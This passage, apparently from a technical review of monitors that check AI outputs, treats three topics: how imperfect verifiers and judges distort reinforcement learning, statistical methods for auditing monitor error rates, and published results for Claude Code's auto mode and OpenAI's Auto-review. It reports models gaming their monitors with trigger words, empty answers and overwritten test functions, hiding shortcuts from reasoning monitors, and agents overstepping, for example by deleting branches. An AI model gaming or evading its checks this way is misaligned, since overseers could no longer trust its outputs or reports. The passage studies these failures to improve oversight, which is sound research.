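This tolerance has limits. Llama-3.1-8B's performance collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4. In other experiments, random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model. In a coding experiment with J fixed at 0.3, misses lowered the final score more than false alarms did. The score was 14.6 when most errors were misses and 16.0 when most were false alarms, compared with 20.8 without errors.

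Systematic errors depend on a feature of the answer or the problem. If the model can't use that feature to earn rewards, the damage tends to be gradual. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which the original MBPP tests accepted some wrong programs during training. This inflated the rewards but hardly changed accuracy on held-out tests, and the problem did not grow over 800 training steps. Wrong answer keys built from the model's own mistakes did more harm, lowering accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. Models can also learn to avoid systematic false alarms. When a checker rejected answers in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese.

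A monitor's worst errors are misses that the model can trigger at will. Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with a verifier that accepted any answer containing the word "python". The trained model answered only 0.6% of problems correctly, compared with 85.6% when trained with a correct verifier. When the verifier instead accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

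### How a rare trick takes over

A high catch rate before training offers little protection against a trick that always passes the monitor. Suppose half of a model's outputs are correct and pass 95% of the time, one in 1,000 uses the trick, and the rest have ordinary defects and pass 20% of the time. In each round, the developer trains the model to reproduce the mix of outputs that passed.

| Training rounds | Correct outputs | Outputs that pass the monitor | Share of defects the monitor catches |
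|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 58% | 80% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 95% | 11% |
| 50 | 97% | 95% | almost none |
| 100 | 75% | 96% | almost none |
| 150 | 19% | 99% | almost none |

At the start, the trick accounts for 1 defect in 500, so a test on 100 known defects would probably miss it. Training first removes the ordinary defects, which greatly improves the model. The trick then slowly replaces correct work because it passes the monitor slightly more often than that work does, so the pass rate keeps rising while the outputs get worse.

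The trick spreads much faster on tasks that the model can't do properly. If there are no correct outputs to reinforce, the trick makes up three-quarters of the model's outputs after five rounds. Real training doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly, but Gupta and Joshi report a similar pattern. In their study, models that could alter their own evaluator succeeded in cheating most readily when rewards were hard to earn honestly.

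Models also learn tricks that nobody planted. When one model was trained against a language-model judge, 94% of its outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. With another judge, training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers. *Steering RL Training* rewarded Qwen3-4B for solving programming problems. Within about 100 training steps, the model learned to overwrite the function that tested its answers, and it did so 79% of the time in the evaluation.

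Known defences are only partly effective. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. They had to use the perfect verifier on every second step to prevent collapse, and even then the model kept producing the trigger. In another experiment, retraining a judge on the tricks that had fooled it prevented all eight collapses, but a new search found other tricks that fooled the retrained judge 9% to 31% of the time.

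Filtering the training data with a monitor carries a similar risk. Stroebl and colleagues warn that outputs passed by an imperfect check can include wrong examples labelled as correct. Gupta and Joshi describe six models trained on data in which only 1.2% of examples contained cheating. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps.

This evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The results show how these failures happen, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how often they would happen in frontier models.

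### Google's accidental penalty

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the reasoning of o3-mini, a more capable OpenAI model, for cheating on coding tasks. They found that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. But they also warn that training a model on the monitor's verdicts can teach it to hide what the monitor is looking for.

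Google later saw something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of earning the reward without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, shortcut-related language in the reasoning fell by 61%, but features of the solutions associated with shortcuts rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

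A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. The catch rate of a monitor that caught every shortcut the model mentioned, and no others, would have fallen from about 89% to 64%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention its shortcuts less often, although the comparison involves only two runs. Google cites the incident to explain why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

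### Training and vouching with the same monitor

The best argument for training on a monitor's verdicts is that it can remove defects at their source, as Deming wanted. In the running example, a monitor that only filters outputs lets 20 defects through in every 10,000 outputs and flags 495 good ones. If training eliminated exactly the 80 defects that the monitor catches, the same 20 would remain, but the developer could switch the monitor off and avoid the false alarms. If the monitor's errors were close to random, training might also remove many of those 20. Keeping the monitor out of training would preserve its value as a test, but the generator would still produce all 100 defects.

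A developer can reasonably use the monitor for training, but needs other evidence before claiming that the trained model is safe, because after such training the monitor would find nothing whether the 20 missed defects had disappeared, remained or multiplied to 2,000. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a trusted measure of success alongside the training reward, and measuring the verifier's errors on the model's own outputs at both the start and the end of training.

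A stronger monitor may be harder to exploit but may still miss problems that its criteria don't cover. In one medical experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge credited answers for meeting criteria on a list. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't actually meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. Yet judges working without the list preferred the original model's answers on 78% of prompts, so the list had left out something important.

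A separate monitor can also share the training monitor's weaknesses. In another experiment, models trained against judges that reason at length learned to fool both those judges and the more trusted judge the researchers used for evaluation. The models' outputs won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

Even a monitor with independent errors loses some of its value if the developer keeps retraining until a model passes. If half of all training runs produce a sound model, and the final check misses 30% of unsound models and rejects 5% of sound ones, 76% of accepted models are sound, however many runs the developer tries. Requiring a second independent check with the same error rates would raise the sound share of accepted models to 91%. But if the developer adjusts the training each time to fix whatever a check flagged, that check becomes part of the training signal, and its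 miss rate may no longer be 30%.

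## Audits: how a monitor's error rates are measured

A developer who has trained a generator on a monitor's verdicts needs to measure the monitor's errors again. Ordinary operation reveals the false alarms but not the misses, because reviewers recheck only the flagged outputs. In the running example, a reviewer who reads all 575 flags finds 495 false alarms. Since nearly all of the 10,000 outputs are good, the false-alarm rate is about 5%. But the reviewer's records would be the same whether the 9,425 passed outputs contained 20 defects, 200 or none.

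Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose result is above a threshold, so they learn little about how many men below it have cancer. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a study overestimates the catch rate if it gives the most trusted test only to people who already tested positive.

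### Auditing the passed outputs

A developer can measure missed defects directly by having a trusted reviewer check a random sample of the passed outputs. Checking 1,000 of the 9,425 at $0.05 each costs $50, five times as much as running the monitor on everything, and finds about two defects. Each defect in the sample represents about 9.4 among all the passed outputs, so the developer would estimate that the monitor missed 19 defects. With the 80 it caught, that makes the miss rate 19 of 99, or 19%. Adding the two sampled defects to the 80 without scaling them up would overstate the catch rate as 80 of 82, or 98%.

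That estimate is very uncertain. With two defects in 1,000, the 95% confidence interval for the defect rate among passed outputs runs from 0.02% to 0.72%, which means 2 to 68 missed defects and a miss rate of 3% to 46%. Klie and colleagues recommend exact intervals like this one for low error rates because the usual textbook approximation performs poorly there. Here, it would give a lower limit below zero. Narrowing the interval for the miss rate to between 16% and 24% would require finding about 60 missed defects by auditing some 28,000 passed outputs.

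If the monitor gives each output a suspicion score, the reviewer can concentrate on the outputs that scored just below the threshold for flagging. The table shows the running example under the bell-curve model, with the same 1,000 checks divided among three groups.

| Passed outputs | Number | Missed defects among them | Number audited | Typical number of defects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most suspicious | 1,003 | 12.6 | 350 | 4 |
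| Middle | 3,472 | 6.7 | 475 | 1 |
| Least suspicious | 4,950 | 0.7 | 175 | 0 |

Scaling up each group separately still gives an estimate of 19 missed defects, but the interval for the miss rate narrows to roughly 6% to 37%. A purely random audit would need about 1,800 checks to be as precise.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this method for estimating how many rule-breaking comments a platform fails to remove. A score that predicts defects poorly makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people judge a random sample from every group. A single audit can still mislead if the monitor consistently misses some kind of defect, since those defects will be in the bottom group. Finding no defects in 175 outputs sampled from that group is consistent with more than 80 in the whole group, so the narrower interval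 depends on the score being informative there.

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) divides items into groups to protect against unreliable scores, and samples the most likely defects more heavily within each group. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses machine-learning scores to choose what to sample when it estimates the share of views that go to prohibited content. A language model then labels the sample, so its labeling errors also affect the estimate.

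Some harmful outputs are so rare that even a large sample would contain none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* makes them more common by sampling from deliberately unsafe versions of the model. This is a form of importance sampling, in which each result gets a weight that reflects how likely the original model was to produce it.

### Correcting an observed flag rate

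A developer who already knows the monitor's error rates can work backwards from the flag rate to the defect rate. The flag rate is the apparent defect rate from the section on statistical theory,

p′ = ps + (1 − p)f = f + p(s − f)

Subtracting f from both sides and dividing by s − f gives

p = (p′ − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimate, after a 1978 paper. In the running example, it gives (5.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 1%, which is correct.

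*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the correction to language models that grade other models' answers. One of its examples is a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. With this judge, a model that is right 50% of the time would score 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 84%. The raw scores differ by 24 percentage points, while the models' true accuracies differ by 40.

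The correction matters most when the true rate is low. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on a scientific paper made the same criticism. The model recognized 87.1% of the matching pairs and wrongly matched 3.2% of the others. With these error rates, a raw rate of 5% becomes 2.1% after correction, while a raw rate of 20% stays at 20%.

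When defects are rare, even a small error in f can badly distort the estimated defect rate. If the developer in the running example put f at 5.5%, the formula would give a defect rate of 0.34%, and at 6% it would give a negative one.

The formula also becomes unreliable as s approaches f, because it divides by s − f (the quantity J from the section on training), and dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the numerator. If a monitor flags 10% of defects and 5% of good outputs, an error of one percentage point in the flag rate changes the estimated defect rate by 20 points. If s equals f, the flag rate doesn't depend on the defect rate and can't be used to estimate it.

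Error rates measured on one model's outputs may also be wrong for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions by two small models. J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's, which was too low to distinguish from zero. Reusing one set of error rates for both models can reverse a comparison. In one of Fiedler's cases, the corrected result favoured the less accurate model with high confidence. Fiedler advises measuring J separately for each model before trusting a comparison, though this requires some of the labels that reuse was meant to save.

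*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) had a similar problem when it used AI judges to find wrong labels in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult test images. Among the images that did not come from the original ImageNet, the corrected share of wrong labels ranged from 42% to 87%, depending on which of four image sets supplied the judges' error rates. With error rates measured against human labels, the share was 48%.

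### Seeded defects

Measuring a catch rate by planting known defects takes much less work than a random audit. In the earlier example of a monitor that catches 40 of 50 known defects, the 95% interval for its catch rate is 66% to 90%. The random audit of 1,000 passed outputs gave a wider range, 54% to 97%.

A seeded test can overstate the monitor's catch rate because planted defects may be much easier to catch than the generator's own, as Tsui's experiments showed. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of planted defects and also finds 80 natural ones. If it catches natural defects at the same rate, there are about 100 and it has missed 20. But if it catches only half of the natural ones, there are 160 and it has missed 80. The seeded test can't distinguish between these cases.

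Using the generator's real mistakes as test cases reduces this problem. On tasks with known answers, the developer can collect every mistake, including those no monitor would flag. For open-ended work, they can reuse defects from user reports and past audits, but these leave out any kind of defect that nobody has noticed. Misses found in a random audit are especially useful, since they are real defects that the monitor failed to catch. They belong in a separate set, though, because a test made up mostly of past misses would understate the overall catch rate.

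### Capture-recapture

Two inspectors can estimate how many defects they both missed, even when the true total is unknown. The method comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a researcher catches some, marks and releases them, and later checks what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose the monitor finds 80 defects, a second inspector independently finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. The monitor found 40 of the second inspector's 50, or 80%. If the two make independent errors, it should also have found 80% of all defects, so the total is 80 / 0.8 = 100. In general,

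estimated total = n1 × n2 / n12

where n1 and n2 are the numbers each inspector found and n12 is the number that both found. The two lists contain 90 different defects, so about 10 remain undiscovered. This assumes that someone has already removed the false alarms from both lists.

Shared errors bias the estimate downwards. In the earlier example of 75 obvious defects and 25 deceptive ones, two checks find 80 defects each, with about 71 in common, so the formula gives a total of 90. Together they have found 89, which suggests that only one is left, although 11 actually are. Defects that neither check can find don't affect the estimate.

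El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated code inspections with 30 defects under 48 combinations of defect difficulty and inspector skill. The basic formula divides by zero when the inspectors find no defects in common. Chapman's version avoids this by adding one to each count and subtracting one from the result. The median estimate was correct when two skilled inspectors looked for equally easy defects, but 53% too low when two-thirds of the defects were much harder to find. El-Emam and Laitenberger still recommend Chapman's version because a team may only need to decide whether to inspect again, and a rough estimate was better for this than the usual practice of never reinspecting.

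If the first inspection removes the defects it finds, there is no overlap to count, but the decline from one inspection to the next carries similar information. Bonett and Woodward (1994), in *Sequential Defect Removal Sampling*, consider a mobile home in which successive inspections find 25, 15 and 8 defects. They estimate a total of 59, of which 11 are still undetected. For two inspections that find x1 and x2 defects, the formula is

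estimated total = x1² / (x1 − x2)

This method also assumes that all defects are equally easy to find. If some have a 30% chance of detection and others 90%, Bonett and Woodward's method, applied to three inspections, estimates 86.5 defects when there are 100. The two ball-bearing inspections described earlier found 63 and then 16 of every 100 defects. From those counts the formula gives a total of 84, which implies that the inspections missed 5 defects when they actually missed 21. Bonett and Woodward suggest sorting defects into types of similar difficulty and estimating each type separately, which requires knowing something beforehand about what makes a defect hard to find. Chun's *Serial Inspection Plan in the Presence of Inspection Errors* proposes a method for successive inspections that works well when the inspectors differ in skill.

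### Estimating error rates from agreement alone

With enough monitors, a developer can try to estimate each monitor's error rates from the pattern of their verdicts. Statisticians call this latent-class analysis, because the true class of each output, good or defective, is hidden. Two monitors are too few. Their verdicts form four combinations, whose shares must add up to 100%, so they provide only three independent figures for five unknowns: the defect rate and each monitor's catch rate and false-alarm rate. Three monitors produce eight combinations, which provide seven independent figures for seven unknowns.

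The calculation works if the monitors' errors are independent and each monitor is better than chance, but shared errors can make its estimates badly wrong. Suppose three copies of the monitor in the running example always give identical verdicts. The simplest explanation is that 5.75% of outputs are defective and the monitors never make a mistake. The calculation would then treat all 495 false alarms as defects and all 20 misses as good outputs. More elaborate statistical models allow for dependent errors, but they have more unknowns and so need more monitors or outside information.

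Known limits on the error rates are one kind of outside information. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses limits on a judge's catch and false-alarm rates to constrain the estimate, and can let these rates vary between groups of outputs. The result can be wrong if the true rates lie outside the limits.

### Combining cheap verdicts with trusted ones

A safer approach is to use the monitor's verdicts on all outputs and correct them with a small random sample of trusted labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this without assumptions about the errors in the predictions. To estimate a defect rate, the developer starts with the monitor's flag rate on all outputs. For each output in the labelled sample, they subtract the monitor's verdict from the trusted one, then add the average difference to the flag rate. In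 the running example, the monitor flags 5.75% of outputs and the average difference is −4.75 percentage points, which gives an estimated defect rate of 1%.

The combined estimate is right on average, but it can be less precise than an estimate from the trusted labels alone. Here the monitor disagrees with the truth on 515 outputs in 10,000, while only 100 are defective, so the difference between the monitor's verdict and the truth varies much more from output to output than the truth does. With the same labelled sample, the combined estimate has about five times the variance of the estimate from trusted labels alone.

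*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by weighting the monitor's verdicts according to how useful they are. In the running example, the best weight is about 0.14, which makes the estimate as precise as it would be with 11% more trusted labels. The gain is small, even though the monitor catches 80% of defects, because most of its flags are false.

The gain is larger if the monitor also determines which outputs the trusted reviewer reads. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives the best way to divide a budget between a cheap rater and an expensive one. Its rule sends an output to the expensive rater with a probability proportional to the cheap rater's typical error on outputs of that kind, capped at 100%. Each result gets a weight of one divided by that probability, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

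In the running example, a pilot study could establish that about 14% of flagged outputs and 0.2% of passed ones are defective. With a $0.001 monitor and a $0.05 trusted check, the rule is to check every flagged output and about 14% of the passed ones. This measures the defect rate as precisely as the trusted check alone would, at 47% of the cost. If the developer had to choose outputs for the trusted check at random, regardless of the monitor's flags, the monitor would save less than 2%.

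Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the approach by estimating how often GPT-4's answers beat Claude 2.1's. The cheap rater was a small Gemma model, and the expensive rater was the majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their method needed about 40% of the usual budget to reach a typical error of five percentage points. Most of this saving came from combining the two raters. Choosing outputs by the cheap rater's uncertainty added little unless that uncertainty varied a lot. The rule also depends on quantities that a developer doesn't know at the start, but the developer can have the expensive rater label the first 200 outputs or borrow the figures from a similar evaluation.

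### A limit on how many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by at most half. The judge's accuracy is how often its verdicts are correct, and the model's is how often its outputs are correct. The theorem assumes that the verdicts are binary, that the judge is right at least half the time, that the developer labels a random sample, and that the estimate is right on average. The limit holds even with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

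The proof has two parts. First, the best possible method multiplies the effective number of labels by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Second, ρ² can't exceed one half under the theorem's conditions.

The second part is easy to see in the terms used for monitors. A generator's accuracy is 1 − p. The monitor is less accurate than this if its misses and false alarms together outnumber the defects, which happens when more than half of its flags are false. Writing t for the share of flags that are true,

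ρ² = [(t − p) / (1 − p)] × [(s − p′) / (1 − p′)]

For a monitor that is better than chance, the first bracket is at most t and the second is at most s. So if at most half of the flags are true, ρ² is at most one half and the multiplier is at most two.

When defects are rare, this limit can easily apply to a monitor. In the running example, the monitor is right 94.85% of the time, while the generator is right 99% of the time. Only 14% of the outputs the monitor flags are defective, so ρ² is 0.10 and the multiplier is 1.11, the same small gain as the weighted estimate gave.

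Dorner and colleagues found that the multiplier was often well below two in practice. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, a weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised the multiplier somewhat, but not above two for frontier models.

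The limit doesn't apply if checking is much easier than producing, because the judge can then be more accurate than the generator. Choosing which outputs to label can also beat the limit. The plan above, which checks every flagged output and 14% of passed outputs, needs about 42% as many trusted labels as random sampling without the monitor.

Without trusted labels, a weaker judge can rank better models lower. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each correctly answers every question the judge gets right, plus some the judge gets wrong. Dorner and colleagues show that scoring these models by the judge's answers exactly reverses their order, because each additional correct answer disagrees with the judge.

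### Has the system changed, or the monitor?

A monitor's error rates can change after the developer measures them, and the flag rate may barely change. If the catch rate in the running example fell from 80% to 40%, the flag rate would fall only from 5.75% to 5.35%. Rechecking the flags would show that true flags had dropped from 80 to 40 per 10,000 outputs, but the same drop would occur if the generator made half as many defects.

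*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses a fixed set of "anchors", old outputs with human labels, to distinguish some changes in the judge from changes in the product. The judge regularly rescores the anchors. A change in the product can't affect them, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels shifts, the judge must have changed. If the ordinary quality alarm goes off and the anchors show no shift within a set period, the method attributes the alarm to a change in the product.

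Checking repeatedly for a shift raises the chance of a false alarm. Li found that a common test, repeated after every new score at the usual 5% level, raised an alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. Li's method instead works like a series of bets that the gap has shifted. If nothing has changed, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the winnings ever reach 100 times the starting stake is at most 1%. The developer can therefore check after every bet without increasing the overall risk of a false alarm.

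Li tested the method on ratings of chatbot answers, with 200 anchors and one anchor check for every five ordinary outputs. It detected a real switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs, after a median of 498 outputs. When a new prompt made the judge stricter, the method attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. When a simulated change made the judge harsher, a setup with only 50 anchors, checked a quarter as often, wrongly attributed the change to the system in 98 of 120 runs. The 200-anchor setup cost about 64% as much as running the strong judge on every output, but it missed real declines in quality in about a third of runs.

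The anchors can't reveal every way a monitor gets worse. If a new generator makes subtler mistakes, an unchanged monitor will score the old anchors as before but miss more of the new defects. The developer should therefore measure the error rates again whenever the generator changes, and after any change to the monitor's model, instructions or threshold. New kinds of task, new rules about what counts as a defect, and training on the monitor's verdicts are also reasons to measure again. Because a supplier may update a model without notice, regular checks are necessary even when the developer has changed nothing.

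### When no trusted inspector exists

All these methods except the agreement models need an auditor whose verdicts are much more accurate than the monitor's. Even a low auditor error rate can badly distort an audit of passed outputs. If the auditor wrongly calls 1% of good outputs defective, they would report about 12 defects in a sample of 1,000 passed outputs, only 2 of them real, and the monitor's estimated miss rate would be 57% instead of 20%. A second reviewer can recheck those 12, but there is no similarly small set to recheck for defects the auditor missed. If the auditor tends to miss the same defects as the monitor, the audit will underestimate the monitor's miss rate.

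An auditor is more likely to share a monitor's errors, and so miss them, if it is also a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) compared judges with reference scores for 54 collections of code. Human experts had scored only 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts had scored the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with a model. Every judge also came from the same model family, so some of the agreement could reflect shared errors.

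Sometimes even experts can't supply a correct verdict, as when the safety researchers in the TASTE study disagreed about which proposal was better. Deming argues in *Some theory of the influence of the inspector and environmental conditions* that it is often wrong to assume an inspection has one correct result. He says any inspection, by person or machine, produces only "marks on paper", and a different inspector might have made different marks. He prefers to speak of acceptable methods of testing, which someone must keep checking for consistency.

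Deming recommends control items, a small random share of the work that every inspector judges independently. In one survey of buried gas pipes, four inspectors worked at 640 sites, 29 of which all four examined. The supervisor used those 29 to see whether anyone was drifting from the others and needed retraining. By the end, differences between inspectors did not detectably add to the uncertainty of the result. Such agreement shows that the inspectors applied the same standard, but they could all have overlooked the same kind of corrosion.

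A developer in this position can still measure the monitor on work whose correctness can be established, such as tasks with known answers or code whose faults later cause failures. They can also count defects found after release. Each confirmed defect raises the minimum number the monitor must have missed, but without a trusted inspector the developer can't put a reliable upper limit on how many more it missed.

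## Records of monitors in use at AI companies

Companies that run monitors on real traffic have published some of the monitors' error rates, as well as their costs and how often they intervene. Most of these figures come from companies testing their own products. Auto mode, the monitor in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has the fullest record, and three outside groups have also tested it.

### How auto mode decides

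Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the monitor. The agent it checks can be a more capable model, such as Opus 4.6 at launch or Opus 5 later. Anthropic tuned the monitor mainly to stop an agent that is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve. In past incidents at the company, agents had deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and had tried to change the structure of a live database.

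In Claude Code, many actions never reach the monitor. The agent can read and search files without being checked. It can also edit files inside the project, because the user can review those changes later. The monitor checks nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

Anthropic's monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's prose or the results of its actions. Leaving out the prose prevents the agent from persuading the monitor to approve something. When Anthropic put the prose and results back, the monitor performed worse on overeager actions. Showing it only the actions, without the user's messages, gave the lowest miss rate, but the monitor then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

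The first stage of the cascade answers yes or no, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons before giving a verdict. Both stages use the same model and the same input except for the final instruction, so the second stage can reuse most of the computation from the first.

A large share of Claude Code's users now use auto mode. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions start in it by default in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

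### What the second stage gained and lost

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real overeager actions and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it shouldn't go.

| | False alarms, real traffic | Misses, real overeager actions | Misses, artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
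| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Misses rose because the second stage can only remove flags, including correct ones. These figures imply that it cleared about 95% of the false alarms it received and 11% of the real overeager actions.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history. The first stage is instructed to block when in doubt, while the second has more opportunity to find this kind of apparent consent, which probably explains some of the added misses. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

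The miss rate is very uncertain because it is based on only 52 real overeager actions. The 17% rate corresponds to nine misses, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 8% to 30%. Narrowing that interval to about five percentage points either way would take roughly 220 real overeager actions. The false-alarm rate is known much more precisely, at between 0.3% and 0.5%.

The 52 cases also exclude any dangerous action that nobody noticed, because each case came from a session where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

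Whether the second stage was worth adding depends on how often the agent attempts something dangerous. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 reviewed actions are dangerous. Adding the second stage then lets through about one more of them but prevents about 810 false alarms. This is worthwhile unless a missed action does more than about 780 times as much harm as a false alarm. A false alarm usually causes one retry, while a missed action could destroy a database. If dangerous actions were ten times rarer, the threshold would be about 7,800 times as much harm.

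Anthropic says the 17% miss rate is a substantial improvement for people who had been running the agent with no checks, but arguably worse than carefully approving each action by hand.

### Auto mode compared with people

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how carefully people approve actions. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but didn't know which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

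The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported how often each stopped a command that the other allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a tester and auto mode would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but 5% of those it allowed, so testers and auto mode tended to miss the same commands.

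People's refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The decline fits the earlier experiments in which inspectors missed more defects when defects were rare, though fatigue or habit could also explain it.

The testers may have been less careful than developers at work, because the code wasn't theirs and they had little to lose, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Real users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, so a person's attention may be more useful at the planning stage.

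The experiment measured only how often the monitor missed dangerous commands, so a monitor that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The 89% score is informative only because other tests found that auto mode rarely blocks ordinary work. The commands were also planted for the test and chosen to be clearly dangerous. The 1,053 trials may have involved far fewer distinct commands, which would make the 89% less certain than if each trial had used a different one.

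Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, pointed out the next day that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the commands. He agreed that it was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wanted more independent confirmation. He preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

The 11% of dangerous commands that auto mode misses matter more if people respond to it by giving agents more freedom. The testers missed 86%, nearly eight times as many. If a user had been approving prompts as carelessly as the testers, switching to auto mode would let fewer dangerous commands through unless the agent attempted nearly eight times as many. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly as a way to leave agents running for hours, and the additional dangerous commands they attempt in that time would offset some of the improvement. A user who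 had been catching 95% of dangerous commands would let more through after switching, even if the agent attempted no more than before. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Evidence from partners and from real sessions

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's monitor by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the monitor, and Apollo then retested it on attacks Anthropic hadn't seen. The monitor caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%, but warns that the 7% doesn't describe real traffic. The improvement on unseen attacks is good evidence that the monitor did more than memorize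 the examples.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work. It also covers only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions three times as often as manual approval sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions were longer, there would be more harm per session overall in auto mode, even though the rate among flagged sessions was 2.4% in auto mode and 6.3% with manual approval. The grader was also a model and may have missed some of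 the same harms as the monitor.

A third test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, covered prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even without the monitor, so the result is better evidence of the agents' resistance to prompt injection than of auto mode's ability to stop it.

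In the same test, 19.03% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with no checks, and 5.83% succeeded when Auto-review, the monitor in OpenAI's Codex, was on. The monitor therefore stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the result, and Anthropic noted that this could change the figures.

OpenAI's own tests were more favourable. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and approved 99.1% of a sample of real actions that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% is not a reliable false-alarm rate, because users who approve almost everything are a poor source of ground truth. Some of the actions that Auto-review denied may have been dangerous even though a user had approved them.

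### Outside tests of auto mode

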